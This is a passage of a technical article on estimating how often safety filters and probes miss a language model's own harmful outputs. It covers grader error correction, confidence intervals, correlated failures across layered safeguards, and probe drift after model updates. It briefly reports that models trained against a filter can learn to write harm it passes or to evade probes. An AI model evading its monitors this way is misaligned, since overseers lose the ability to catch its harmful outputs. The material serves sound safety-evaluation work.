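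Suppose the grader wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless outputs harmful. In a million outputs, this adds about 1,000 false misses to the 40 real ones. The apparent miss rate is then 1,040 / (1,040 + 69), or 94%. Dobi and colleagues make the same calculation for a case where 0.1% of content breaks a policy, and find that a 0.1% false positive rate makes about half of the measured violations false. Misses in the invented service are 25 times rarer than those violations, so there are 25 false misses for every real one. Pinterest tunes its grader's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, and treats a sudden rise in measured violations as suspect until people have checked the items that contribute most to it.

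A standard formula corrects for a grader's mistakes if their rates are known. Let sensitivity be the share of harmful outputs that the grader calls harmful, and specificity the share of harmless outputs that it calls harmless. The share of all outputs that the grader calls harmful is

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

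Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders. In the example, the grader's specificity is 99.9%. If it also catches every harmful output, the apparent rate is 0.104%, or 1,040 in a million. The formula subtracts the 1,000 expected false misses and returns the correct rate of 40 in a million.

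In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled outputs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to do this with a separate calibration set. But when failures are rare, the correction requires a more precise estimate of the false positive rate than the developer can realistically get. If the developer estimates the rate as 0.09% instead of 0.10%, the formula returns 140 misses per million. If the estimate is 0.11%, it returns minus 60. To estimate the number of harmless outputs wrongly counted as misses to within about 10 per million, the developer would need a calibration set with roughly ten million correctly labelled harmless outputs.

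Having a person read the 1,040 outputs that the grader marked harmful and discard the false positives is much less work. But nobody reads the outputs that the grader called harmless, so any harmful ones among them are still missed. The verification bias then comes from the grader instead of the filter. The formula is more useful for test sets in which a large share of the outputs are harmful.

### When the correction breaks down

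*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than one. If a grader labels 60% of harmful outputs and 50% of harmless ones as harmful, the formula divides by 0.1, so any error in the apparent rate becomes ten times as large. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly one, the grader's verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

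The correction also fails when the grader flags nothing. In Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), *Catching One in Five*, a company examined the automated quality check on its own food-ordering agent. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the apparent rate is zero, the formula returns zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.

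The language model acting as judge recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring scheme covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all of its notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The final pass-or-fail check didn't use these scores and depended only on technical failures and a few fixed rules. The study is about ordering coffee rather than dangerous content, but a safety grader could fail in the same way if its policy has no category for a kind of harm or its verdict doesn't take its notes into account.

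*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for each new model assumes the grader behaves the same on every model's outputs. The paper also considers an estimator that starts from the human labels in the calibration set and uses the grader's verdicts on a larger sample to reduce noise. If the labelled outputs come from the model under test, this estimator doesn't assume that the grader's errors carry over from another model. For the invented service, though, a random set of 5,000 labelled outputs would contain about half a failure on average.

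### Misses that the grader also overlooks

A grader can overlook some harmful outputs without biasing the estimated miss rate. If the grader recognises 80% of the harmful outputs that the filter caught and 80% of those that the filter missed, the grader counts about 55 of the 69 caught and 32 of the 40 missed. The estimated miss rate is 32 / 87, still 37%.

The estimated miss rate is too low when the grader and the filter overlook the same outputs. Suppose the grader recognises 95% of the failures that the filter caught but only half of those it missed. It then counts about 66 caught and 20 missed, and the estimated miss rate drops to 23%. Correcting for the grader's overall sensitivity of 78% scales both counts up by the same factor, so the estimate stays at 23%. The developer would need to know the grader's sensitivity separately for caught and missed failures. Measuring it for missed failures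 requires a collection of known misses, which the developer lacks. The developer could add misses that people confirmed in earlier tests to the material and count how many the grader recognises, though these may be easier to recognise than the rest.

Checking flagged and passed outputs by different methods creates a similar bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs, in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive X-ray examination. For the rest, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. According to the guide, using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. A developer introduces this bias by sending flagged outputs to human experts and passed ones to an automatic grader. With the grader above, the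 experts would confirm all 69 caught failures and the grader would find 20 of the misses, for an estimated miss rate of 22%.

Automatic judges seem to share many of their errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared general language models acting as judges with two models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, much as a filter does. When the first of these two models, Jev, was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the second, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

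The tasks were things like scoring essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies, so the percentages can't be applied to safety. Some of the human labels may also have been wrong, in which case a correct verdict would count as a shared error. But the result is a good reason to doubt that a grader will find a filter's misses just because it has a different design or comes from a different company.

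### How reliable graders have been

In their study of layered safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed checked their grader's consistency unusually carefully. The grader was a language model that scored responses against a rubric, with its randomness set to zero. They sent it the same material twice in 6,474 pairs of calls. The score differed in 17.6% of pairs, and the verdict on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7%. For their main results, they therefore graded each distinct response five times and took the majority verdict.

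The grader also refused to judge 240 of the 8,003 responses, 197 of which came from the more successful of the two main kinds of attack. A second grader, from another developer, judged all 240 and called 167 of them harmful. If the researchers had counted refusals as harmless, they would have underestimated that attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. Excluding the refused responses would make a filter's miss rate look too high if the harmful ones were mostly explicit answers that the filter catches easily, and too low if they were mostly answers that it passes.

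One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. The sample deliberately favoured hard cases, with 341 responses on which the grader's five verdicts had split, 197 on which it had refused, and only 80 on which it had been unanimous. The second grader's verdicts were used where the first had refused. Measured against the researcher's labels, the automatic graders had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.69. About 15% of the responses they called harmful were harmless by the researcher's judgement, and they missed 31% of the responses the researcher called harmful.

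These figures would probably be better on a random sample. But even on the 80 unanimous cases, the human annotator agreed with the grader only 79% of the time, which suggests that repeated grading removes random variation but not consistent mistakes. The annotator wasn't a perfect reference either, and gave the same answer for only 93% of 124 responses when relabelling them later. A second annotator might have disagreed more often.

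*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) shows how much relabelling can change a published miss rate. The paper describes an input filter that judges requests against a long written policy. The filter's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which it disagreed with the labels in public benchmarks. They judged that 77% of the apparent misses and 3% of the apparent false alarms were labelling mistakes. Correcting these labels lowered the miss rate of the filter's smaller version from 9.5% to 3.1%.

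Some of the corrections are easy to accept. The benchmarks had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, along with a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Another request, in Spanish, asked how to stalk someone's photos on Facebook, and the developers ruled it safe because it concerned public photos. Other reviewers might well disagree. The developers were checking their own product against their own policy, so the 3.1% partly measures whether the filter follows that policy, and a service with a stricter definition of harm would get a higher figure. (For the larger version, the report gives two different starting miss rates, 7.7% and 9.6%.)

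They describe the corrected figures as conservative because they still counted ambiguous and unreviewed cases as errors. But they reviewed only disagreements between the benchmark and the filter, so they would have missed harmful requests that both treated as safe. Suppose a test set has 100 examples labelled harmful and the filter passes 10 of them, 5 of which are really harmless. Relabelling those 5 lowers the miss rate from 10% to 5 / 95, or 5.3%. If the set also contains 5 harmful examples that the benchmark labelled harmless and the filter passed, the true miss rate is 10 / 100, the same as before relabelling. To find such examples, reviewers would have to check a sample of the cases in which the filter and the benchmark agreed, preferably without knowing the filter's verdict.

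## How many failures are needed, and how long the estimate lasts

Even with representative sampling and a perfect grader, an estimate can be far from the true miss rate by chance. The size of this error depends on how many failures the developer finds. Reading another 100,000 harmless outputs doesn't reduce the error, because they carry no information about how often the filter misses harmful ones.

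### Counting failures

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. The Clopper-Pearson interval is one such range for the miss rate, calculated from exact binomial probabilities. If a filter misses k of n failures, the upper end is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would.

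The table applies it to samples from the invented service, where a developer has to read about 9,200 random responses to find one failure.

| Failures found | Misses | 95% interval for the miss rate | Random responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12% to 74% | 92,000 |
| 100 | 37 | 28% to 47% | 917,000 |
| 1,000 | 370 | 34% to 40% | 9.2 million |

For planning, a simpler approximation is good enough:

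margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the expected miss rate. With p = 37%, a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 90 failures, or some 830,000 random responses. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

Sending the invented model 1,000 hard harmful requests would also produce about 100 failures and an interval about as narrow as the one from 917,000 random responses. But that interval would apply only to the miss rate on hard requests.

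The same rule holds for a model's failure probability. Angell and colleagues give the example of an estimate of 0.1% from 10,000 answers, which means ten harmful ones. The Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%, nearly a factor of four, despite the 10,000 answers. (The paper prints the upper limit as 0.018%, apparently a slip in the exponent.)

These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for grading errors or a badly chosen set of requests. They also give every failure equal weight, so they are too narrow for importance-sampled failures, whose effective sample size is smaller than the number of failures.

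### When no misses turn up

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A filter that catches all of 30 failures could therefore still miss up to about 10%. (This is a one-sided limit. The upper end of the two-sided interval is about 3.7/n.)

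In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues trained a toxicity filter from Llama-3.1-8B that caught all 100 harmful prompts in its test. By the 3/n rule, it could still miss up to 3% of such prompts. On 10,000 other harmful prompts, the filter scored some far below its threshold.

To show that a miss rate is below 1%, a developer needs 300 failures without a miss, which takes about 2.75 million random responses from the invented service. A single miss raises the requirement to about 470 failures, or 4.3 million responses. Good filters will often miss at least one of the first 300. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching them all.

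It takes far fewer failures to show that a filter is bad than to show that it is good. If the invented filter's developer believed it missed fewer than 1% of failures, the first ten failures would almost certainly reveal the mistake, since a filter with a 37% miss rate has only a 1% chance of catching all ten.

### Failures that come in clusters

The binomial calculation treats each failure as a separate piece of evidence. Ten harmful answers to the same prompt often resemble each other, and a filter that misses one will probably miss others. A standard correction from survey statistics is

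effective number of failures = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of failures per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the filter's verdicts on two failures from the same prompt. Suppose a developer collects 100 failures, ten from each of ten prompts, and ρ is 0.5. The effective number is 100 / 5.5, or about 18, and the margin around 37% grows from 9 percentage points to 22. If the filter always gives the same verdict on every answer to a prompt, the 100 failures are worth only ten.

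Clusters also form around users, jailbreak templates and topics. A practical approach is to resample whole clusters instead of single failures when calculating the interval. Using more prompts with fewer answers each makes the clusters smaller.

### Kinds of harm and severity

An overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate for one kind of harm, but measuring each kind separately requires enough failures of that kind. Suppose weapons advice makes up 5% of a service's failures, and the developer wants to estimate its miss rate to within ten percentage points. If that rate is also near 37%, the developer needs 90 weapons failures. Finding them in random traffic would take about 16.5 million responses, containing about 1,800 failures of all kinds. Targeted test prompts are the only realistic source of enough failures in a category this rare. A developer who has only nine weapons failures from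 ordinary traffic, all of them caught, can conclude only that the miss rate for weapons advice is below about 28%.

Some developers may prefer a single figure that gives serious harms more weight:

severity-weighted miss rate = total severity of missed failures / total severity of all failures

Suppose 95 of 100 failures are minor, with a severity of 1, and five are grave, with a severity of 50. The filter misses 36 minor failures and one grave one. The plain miss rate is 37%, while the weighted rate is (36 + 50) / (95 + 250), or 25%. If the filter had caught that grave failure, the weighted rate would be 10%. If it had missed a second, the rate would be 39%. The effective sample size for these weights is about nine, so the weighted figure is far less certain than the plain one. It also depends on someone's judgement that a grave failure is 50 times as bad as a minor one. Reporting grave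 failures separately, with their count, avoids both problems.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer may also want to estimate how bad the worst request will be among far more requests than anyone can test. Jones and colleagues do this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They apply it to each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to that request shows the harmful behaviour.

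Their method extrapolates how this probability grows among the riskiest requests with the number of requests. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). It then plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fits a straight line through them. Extending the line gives, for example, the score that only one request in 100,000 should exceed.

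Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have one of at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so it is multiplied by two thirds. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by two thirds again, giving 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 requests therefore has a forecast failure probability of about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, which is far higher than that of any request in the test.

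Jones and colleagues tested the method on their requests about dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They report that forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

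Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same advice. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers per request and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts also assume that future requests resemble the tested ones. The simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, but a real service may be millions of times the size of the test.

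Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They ask how likely it is that at least one of n new requests has a failure probability above some level:

chance = 1 − (share of tested requests at or below that level)ⁿ

If 1% of tested requests are above the level, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests will be above it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This calculation doesn't extrapolate beyond the test results, so it gives a chance of zero for any level that no tested request exceeded, however many new requests arrive.

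They used a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful queries to predict the rest, and found good agreement. But each query had 25 rewordings, so a random split puts versions of nearly every query in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar queries, but not how well it handles new topics.

A developer could adapt either method to the filter's misses by counting only harmful answers that the filter passes, but neither paper does this.

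### A new model version

An old estimate may no longer hold for a new version of the guarded model, which can fail on different requests or in different words. A filter that reads only text and has its own fixed weights will still classify the same text the same way. A probe may not, because it reads the model's activations, and an update can change those even when the text is the same.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and tested the same probes, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update to the models. Duan measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful prompt, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; 50% is no better than guessing. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by five points or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of tests. Fine-tuning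 did so in 43% to 54%. The share of tests with a drop this large also varied by task, from 57% for probes that detect private information to 8% for those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. An update can therefore make the estimate for one kind of harm obsolete while barely affecting the estimate for another.

A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee a stable miss rate, because AUROC ignores the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set their probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell by less than half a point. The update lowered the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, so their ranking barely changed but far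 fewer prompts reached the threshold.

This was the only one of 18 tests in which the false-alarm rate fell by half or more. In ten tests it at least doubled, and the probe also caught more harmful prompts. All these rates come from benchmark prompts, so they show how far a probe's performance can shift, but they don't measure how often it misses harmful outputs from its own model.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from embeddings, the vectors a language model computes from a text. People wrote the 10,000 comments, and two small Qwen models produced the embeddings. They then altered the test embeddings with random noise, a fixed shift or a rotation, but left the classifier unchanged. At a drift setting of about 0.02 to 0.03, AUROC fell from at least 85% to about 50%.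 The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, and 72% of its mistakes were made with confidence above 80%.

The experiment simulated drift and included no real model update. The paper describes a setting of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but under its own formula for random noise, adding that much to each of 896 dimensions turns an embedding by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently and list the true size of the drift as unknown. AUROC never moved by more than 0.6 points in the real updates that Shire and Kim tested. The collapse is therefore a poor prediction of a typical update's effect, and it doesn't apply to filters that read text with their own fixed weights. The experiment does show that an operator can't rely on a classifier's confidence to tell whether the classifier has stopped working.

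### A new threshold

Changing the filter's threshold also invalidates the old estimate, but a developer who has kept the filter's score for each labelled failure can recalculate the miss rate without new data. One filter that Kezins and colleagues trained, based on the older language model BERT, missed 14 of 100 harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.48 and none at 0.13. The lower threshold also raised false alarms from 6 to 59 in 100 harmless prompts.

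The perfect result at 0.13 was guaranteed, because the researchers had set that threshold at the lowest score of any harmful prompt in the same test. A developer who uses a set of failures to choose a threshold should measure the miss rate on a fresh set.

### Training the model against the filter

Developers can also improve the model by penalising outputs that a filter flags during training. This tends to remove the failures that the filter detects and leave those it misses.

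In the invented service, the filter catches 69 of the model's 109 failures and misses 40. Suppose training removes 90% of the failures the filter catches and has no effect on the others.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the filter catches | 69 | 7 |
| Failures the filter misses | 40 | 40 |
| All failures | 109 | 47 |
| Own-failure miss rate | 37% | 85% |

The model now fails less than half as often, yet just as many harmful outputs reach users. A developer who multiplied the new failure count by the old miss rate would expect 17 harmful outputs per million requests to reach users, when the actual number is still 40. The developer couldn't detect this error from the benchmark, because the filter hasn't changed and still misses 5.8% of the benchmark's examples.

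The outcome is worse if the model learns to write the same harmful content in ways that the filter passes. If ten of the 62 removed failures return in a form that the filter misses, 50 harmful outputs reach users, more than before the training. Shire and Kim cite research in which models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade some probe designs but not others.

The same selection occurs, but more weakly, when a developer uses the filter to clean training data or to choose the best of several answers. Training against a different filter helps only to the extent that the two filters miss different failures.

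A small fresh sample would be enough to detect a change this large. A sample of 20 failures would contain 13 or more misses only about 1% of the time if the miss rate were still 37%, but almost always if it were 85%. But the trained model fails less often, so finding 20 failures now takes about 425,000 random responses.

### What a guarantee for the filter would add

Because sampling takes so much work, it would be useful to prove mathematically that a filter catches a whole class of harmful inputs. Kezins and colleagues tried to prove this for three toxicity filters. Each filter turns a prompt into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts the list into a score. They drew a box around the lists for known toxic prompts. Because the final layer is a weighted sum followed by a function that only increases, they could calculate the exact lowest score in the box. If that score is above the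 threshold, the filter will certainly flag every prompt whose list falls inside the box.

Every box failed for all three filters. This was partly to be expected, because some of the prompts used to build the boxes already scored below the threshold, and a box that contains a missed prompt cannot pass. The researchers also fitted a probability distribution to the same lists and calculated that the filters would flag 90%, 80% and 55% of harmful prompts drawn from it. These figures depend on how well the fitted distribution matches real toxic prompts.

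A successful certificate would cover prompts that nobody has tested. For a filter that reads only text, it would also survive a new version of the guarded model, because nothing in the proof depends on that model. But it would not tell a developer how many of the model's failures fall inside the certified region. The most it could establish is

own-failure miss rate ≤ share of the model's failures outside the certified region

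and estimating that share requires a sample of the model's own failures. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 failures that all fall inside, the same number a developer would need to test the filter directly.

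## What goes wrong when failure rates are multiplied

Measuring how often a filter misses its own model's failures can take hundreds of failures and millions of responses. Multiplication seems to avoid this work. A developer can multiply the model's failure rate by the filter's miss rate on a benchmark and get a residual rate without running the filter on any of the model's own failures.

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply the usual calculation to direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions meant to override the developer's. They assume, for illustration, that the model refuses 60% of these attacks, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. The share that gets past all three is then 40% × 30% × 50%, or 6.0%. Their simulation of 2,000 requests for each kind of attack came within 1.5 percentage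 points of the formula, but it used the same assumed rates and treated the layers as independent, so it only checks the arithmetic.

The product of the failure rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. Darapaneni and colleagues describe three ways they might not. An input that fools a model may also fool a filter built from the same family of models. Two filters may both be unable to read a request in Telugu spelled with Latin letters. And in designs that separate a model with tool access from one that reads untrusted documents, an attack that crosses from one to the other leaves a single layer of protection. The researchers still recommend the calculation as a starting point, because it shows which attacks face only one safeguard or none.

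### The exact formula for two layers

Let p₁ be the share of harmful requests on which the model fails, and p₂ the share on which the filter would miss a harmful answer, whether or not the model gives one. p₂ is defined this way because an output filter has nothing harmful to miss when the model refuses. The benchmark in the invented example measures p₂.

The table sorts the example's 10,000 harmful requests by what the model does and what the filter would do.

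| | Filter would catch a harmful answer | Filter would miss it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails | 69 | 40 | 109 |
| Model doesn't fail | 9,351 | 540 | 9,891 |
| All | 9,420 | 580 | 10,000 |

Multiplying 1.09% by 5.8% predicts 6.3 harmful outputs per 10,000 harmful requests, and the true 40 is 6.4 times as many.

The correlation between the two kinds of failure accounts for the difference. Give each request a 1 if the model fails on it and a 0 if it doesn't, and do the same for the filter. The covariance of these two indicators is the joint rate (the share of requests on which both fail) minus p₁ × p₂. The standard deviation of an indicator is √(p × (1 − p)). The correlation, written φ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and rearranging that definition gives

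joint rate = p₁ × p₂ + φ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed use this formula for pairs of safeguards. In the example, the covariance is 0.402% − 0.063%, or 0.339%, and the standard deviations are 0.104 and 0.234, so φ is about 0.14. Even a φ this small makes the prediction wrong by a factor of more than six.

Both rates have to describe the same requests. If half of the benchmark's examples were hard, the filter would miss 21% of all the examples, and multiplication would predict 23 harmful outputs. That is closer to 40, but only because the benchmark's excess of hard requests offsets part of the error. Both layers also have to receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that some safeguards change the prompt before the next layer receives it, and the formula doesn't describe such a system if the rates come from separate tests of each layer.

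### Why the error grows as failures get rarer

Dividing the true joint rate by the predicted one gives the error factor:

error factor = 1 + φ × √((1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (p₁ × p₂))

In the example, the square root is 38.4, so the factor is 1 + 0.14 × 38.4, or 6.4. The two failure rates appear in the denominator, so the same correlation produces a larger factor when failures are rare. The next table keeps φ at 0.14 and gives both layers the same failure rate.

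| Failure rate of each layer | Joint rate predicted by multiplying | True joint rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.3% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.15% | 15 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.014% | 141 |

When both layers fail at the same rate p and their failures have correlation φ, the second layer misses a share p + φ × (1 − p) of the first layer's failures, which is never less than φ. If φ is well above 1%, improving both layers from 1% to 0.1% therefore reduces the combined failure rate only about tenfold, compared with the hundredfold reduction you would get by multiplying the rates.

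The error from multiplying failure rates is harder to notice when the rates are high. Suppose that 10% of the injection attacks in the illustration by Darapaneni and colleagues are in a language that neither filter can read, while the filters' overall failure rates stay the same. The input filter then misses these attacks and another 20% of all attacks, and the output filter misses them and another 40%. If everything else is independent, 7.6% of attacks get through instead of 6.0%. A developer could easily overlook an error that small in a test, and then rely on the same method for much rarer failures.

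In practice, φ changes with the failure rates. If the invented model became ten times less likely to fail on every kind of request, φ would fall from 0.14 to 0.04, but the error factor would still be 6.4. A small correlation is therefore no evidence that multiplying the failure rates is safe.

When failures become rarer because they are confined to a smaller set of hard requests, multiplying the failure rates underestimates the joint rate by a larger factor. Suppose neither the model nor the filter ever fails on easy requests. If 10% of requests are hard, the model fails on 1% of all requests and the filter would miss 4%. Multiplication predicts a joint rate of 0.04%, but the true rate is 0.4%, ten times higher. If only 1% of requests were hard, the individual rates would be 0.1% and 0.4%, and multiplication would predict 0.0004%. The true joint rate would be 0.04%, a hundred times higher.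 The correlation φ barely changes between the two cases, from 0.18 to 0.20.

Dividing the own-failure miss rate by the benchmark miss rate gives the same error factor, 37 / 5.8 = 6.4. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes this ratio for an AI builder that writes software and an AI checker that checks it, and calls it the "coincident-failure ratio". It is the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws that someone planted independently. The ratio is 1 if the builder and checker fail independently and above 1 if they tend to fail together.

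### Shared difficulty is enough

Within each class of request in the invented example, easy or hard, the filter misses the same share of harmful answers whether or not the model is likely to give one. Multiplying within each class gives the right answer, which is 9,000 × 0.1% × 2% = 0.18 for easy requests and 1,000 × 10% × 40% = 40 for hard ones. The error appears only when a developer averages each layer's rate over both classes before multiplying.

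Ghanem gives the general form of this argument. Let b(x) be the chance that the model fails on request x, and t(x) the chance that the filter would miss a harmful answer to it. If the two are independent for any given request, then

joint rate = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

In the example, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (10% − 0.1%) × (40% − 2%), or 34 per 10,000. Adding the 6.3 per 10,000 that multiplication predicts gives 40 per 10,000. The covariance can't be negative if neither layer becomes less likely to fail as some underlying difficulty increases. It is zero if one layer fails equally often on every request.

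Reliability engineers had the same problem with redundant software. According to Ghanem, Knight and Leveson found that 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose a developer trains a different filter mainly on disguised requests, and it misses 6% of harmful answers to easy requests and 4% of those to hard ones. Its benchmark miss rate is still 5.8%, but it misses only about 4.5 of the model's 109 failures, fewer than the 6.3 expected from multiplying the rates. The earlier filter has the same benchmark score but lets through almost nine times as many harmful outputs. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately using different methods can, in principle, make joint failures rarer than they would be if the methods failed independently.

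Multiplying within classes and adding up the results corrects the calculation only if the classes are fine enough, and the same is true of reweighting. Suppose hard requests are split as before into single messages, where the filter misses 20% of failures, and long conversations, where it misses 60%, but the model now fails on 2% of single messages and 18% of long conversations. Across hard requests, the model's average failure rate is still 10% and the filter's average miss rate is still 40%, so the calculation still gives 40 misses. The filter would actually miss 2 of 10 failures on single messages and 54 of 90 in long conversations, for a total of 56.

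Shared difficulty may not be the only cause. Ghanem argues that systems trained on similar data, or descended from the same model, also tend to treat the same things as normal. A model that tends to produce a certain kind of flaw would then also tend to miss it. If that is right, a filter built from the model it guards could do worse on that model's failures than on equally difficult failures by other models. Ghanem hypothesises more broadly that AI systems that build, defend and test software fail together across all three tasks, but says nobody has yet measured this directly.

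Estimating the residual rate doesn't require knowing why the model and filter fail on the same requests. The own-failure miss rate is measured on the model's own failures, so it already includes the effects of shared difficulty and any further resemblance between the two. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because switching to a filter from another company might remove a shared blind spot but won't make a disguised request any easier to recognise.

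### Limits that need no assumption

A developer can put limits on the joint failure rate without knowing how the two layers' failures overlap. The joint rate can't exceed the smaller of the two failure rates, because every joint failure is also a failure of each layer. It can't be lower than p₁ + p₂ − 1, or than zero if that sum is negative. For the invented service, this means that between 0 and 109 harmful outputs reach users per 10,000 harmful requests. The upper limit is the number of times the model fails, so it assumes that the filter misses every harmful output.

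Because of the upper limit, the true number can be at most 17 times the prediction, which is one divided by the larger failure rate (1 / 5.8%). If the developer reduced the benchmark miss rate to 0.1%, the upper limit would fall to 10 per 10,000, provided that the benchmark still matched the requests in use. But the prediction would fall to 0.11 per 10,000, so the true number could be up to 92 times the prediction. An overestimate is less serious, because the prediction was already low and the true number can't be less than zero.

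The same limits restrict φ. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives its largest possible value, when p₁ is the smaller rate, as

largest φ = √(p₁ × (1 − p₂) / (p₂ × (1 − p₁)))

For the invented service, the maximum φ is 0.42, so the observed 0.14 is a third of the maximum. Two layers with very different failure rates can have a low φ even if the better layer never fails alone. Yang therefore reports both φ and its share of the maximum in a study of checks on AI agents' actions. In that study, two AI judges together missed 5.2% of the actions they should have blocked, compared with the 1.1% predicted by multiplying their failure rates.

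Correlation has the opposite effect when every layer has to work. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for agents such as care robots. One layer checks the robot's plan against the user's wishes and the rules, another checks whether the surroundings are suitable, and a third controls its movements. No layer can do another's job, so the robot is unsafe if any of them fails. Bensalem and colleagues show, without assuming independence, that the probability of safe operation is at least the sum of the three layers' success probabilities minus 2.

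Suppose each of three layers fails 5% of the time. The system's failure rate depends on how the failures overlap and on whether one working layer is enough.

| Overlap between failures | System failure rate if one working layer is enough | System failure rate if every layer must work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15% |
| Independent | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Complete | 5% | 5% |

When one working layer is enough, assuming that layers fail independently can make a system look 400 times safer than it is. This case applies to a model and a filter that screen for the same harms (middle column). When every layer must work, the same assumption errs on the side of caution and can make the system look up to three times more dangerous than it is. This applies to a filter for weapons advice and a filter for fraud (right-hand column), because neither can catch what the other misses.

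### Three or more layers

With more layers, each rate has to be conditional on the failure of all the earlier ones:

joint rate = P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails | layer 1 fails) × P(layer 3 fails | layers 1 and 2 fail)

Suppose the invented service adds a second output filter that also misses 2% of harmful answers to easy requests and 40% of those to hard ones, and the two filters' misses are independent within each class. The second filter's benchmark miss rate is also 5.8%, so multiplying all three rates predicts 0.37 harmful outputs per 10,000 harmful requests. The true number is 16, or 44 times the prediction.

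A developer who measured the second filter on the model's own failures would get a much better estimate, but it would still be slightly too optimistic. The second filter misses 37% of all the model's failures, and 37% of 40 is 15. But it misses 40% of the failures that the first filter passed, because nearly all of those come from hard requests.

Each additional filter of this kind removes about 60% of the remaining failures, rather than the 94% expected from the benchmark. The developer would need six filters to get below one harmful output per 10,000 harmful requests, rather than the two expected from multiplying failure rates.

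Measuring the conditional rates also gets harder with every layer, because each filter leaves fewer failures to test the next one on. Estimating the first filter's miss rate to within about ten percentage points took some 90 failures, which required 830,000 random responses. Testing the second filter on 90 failures that the first one let through requires about 2.2 million responses.

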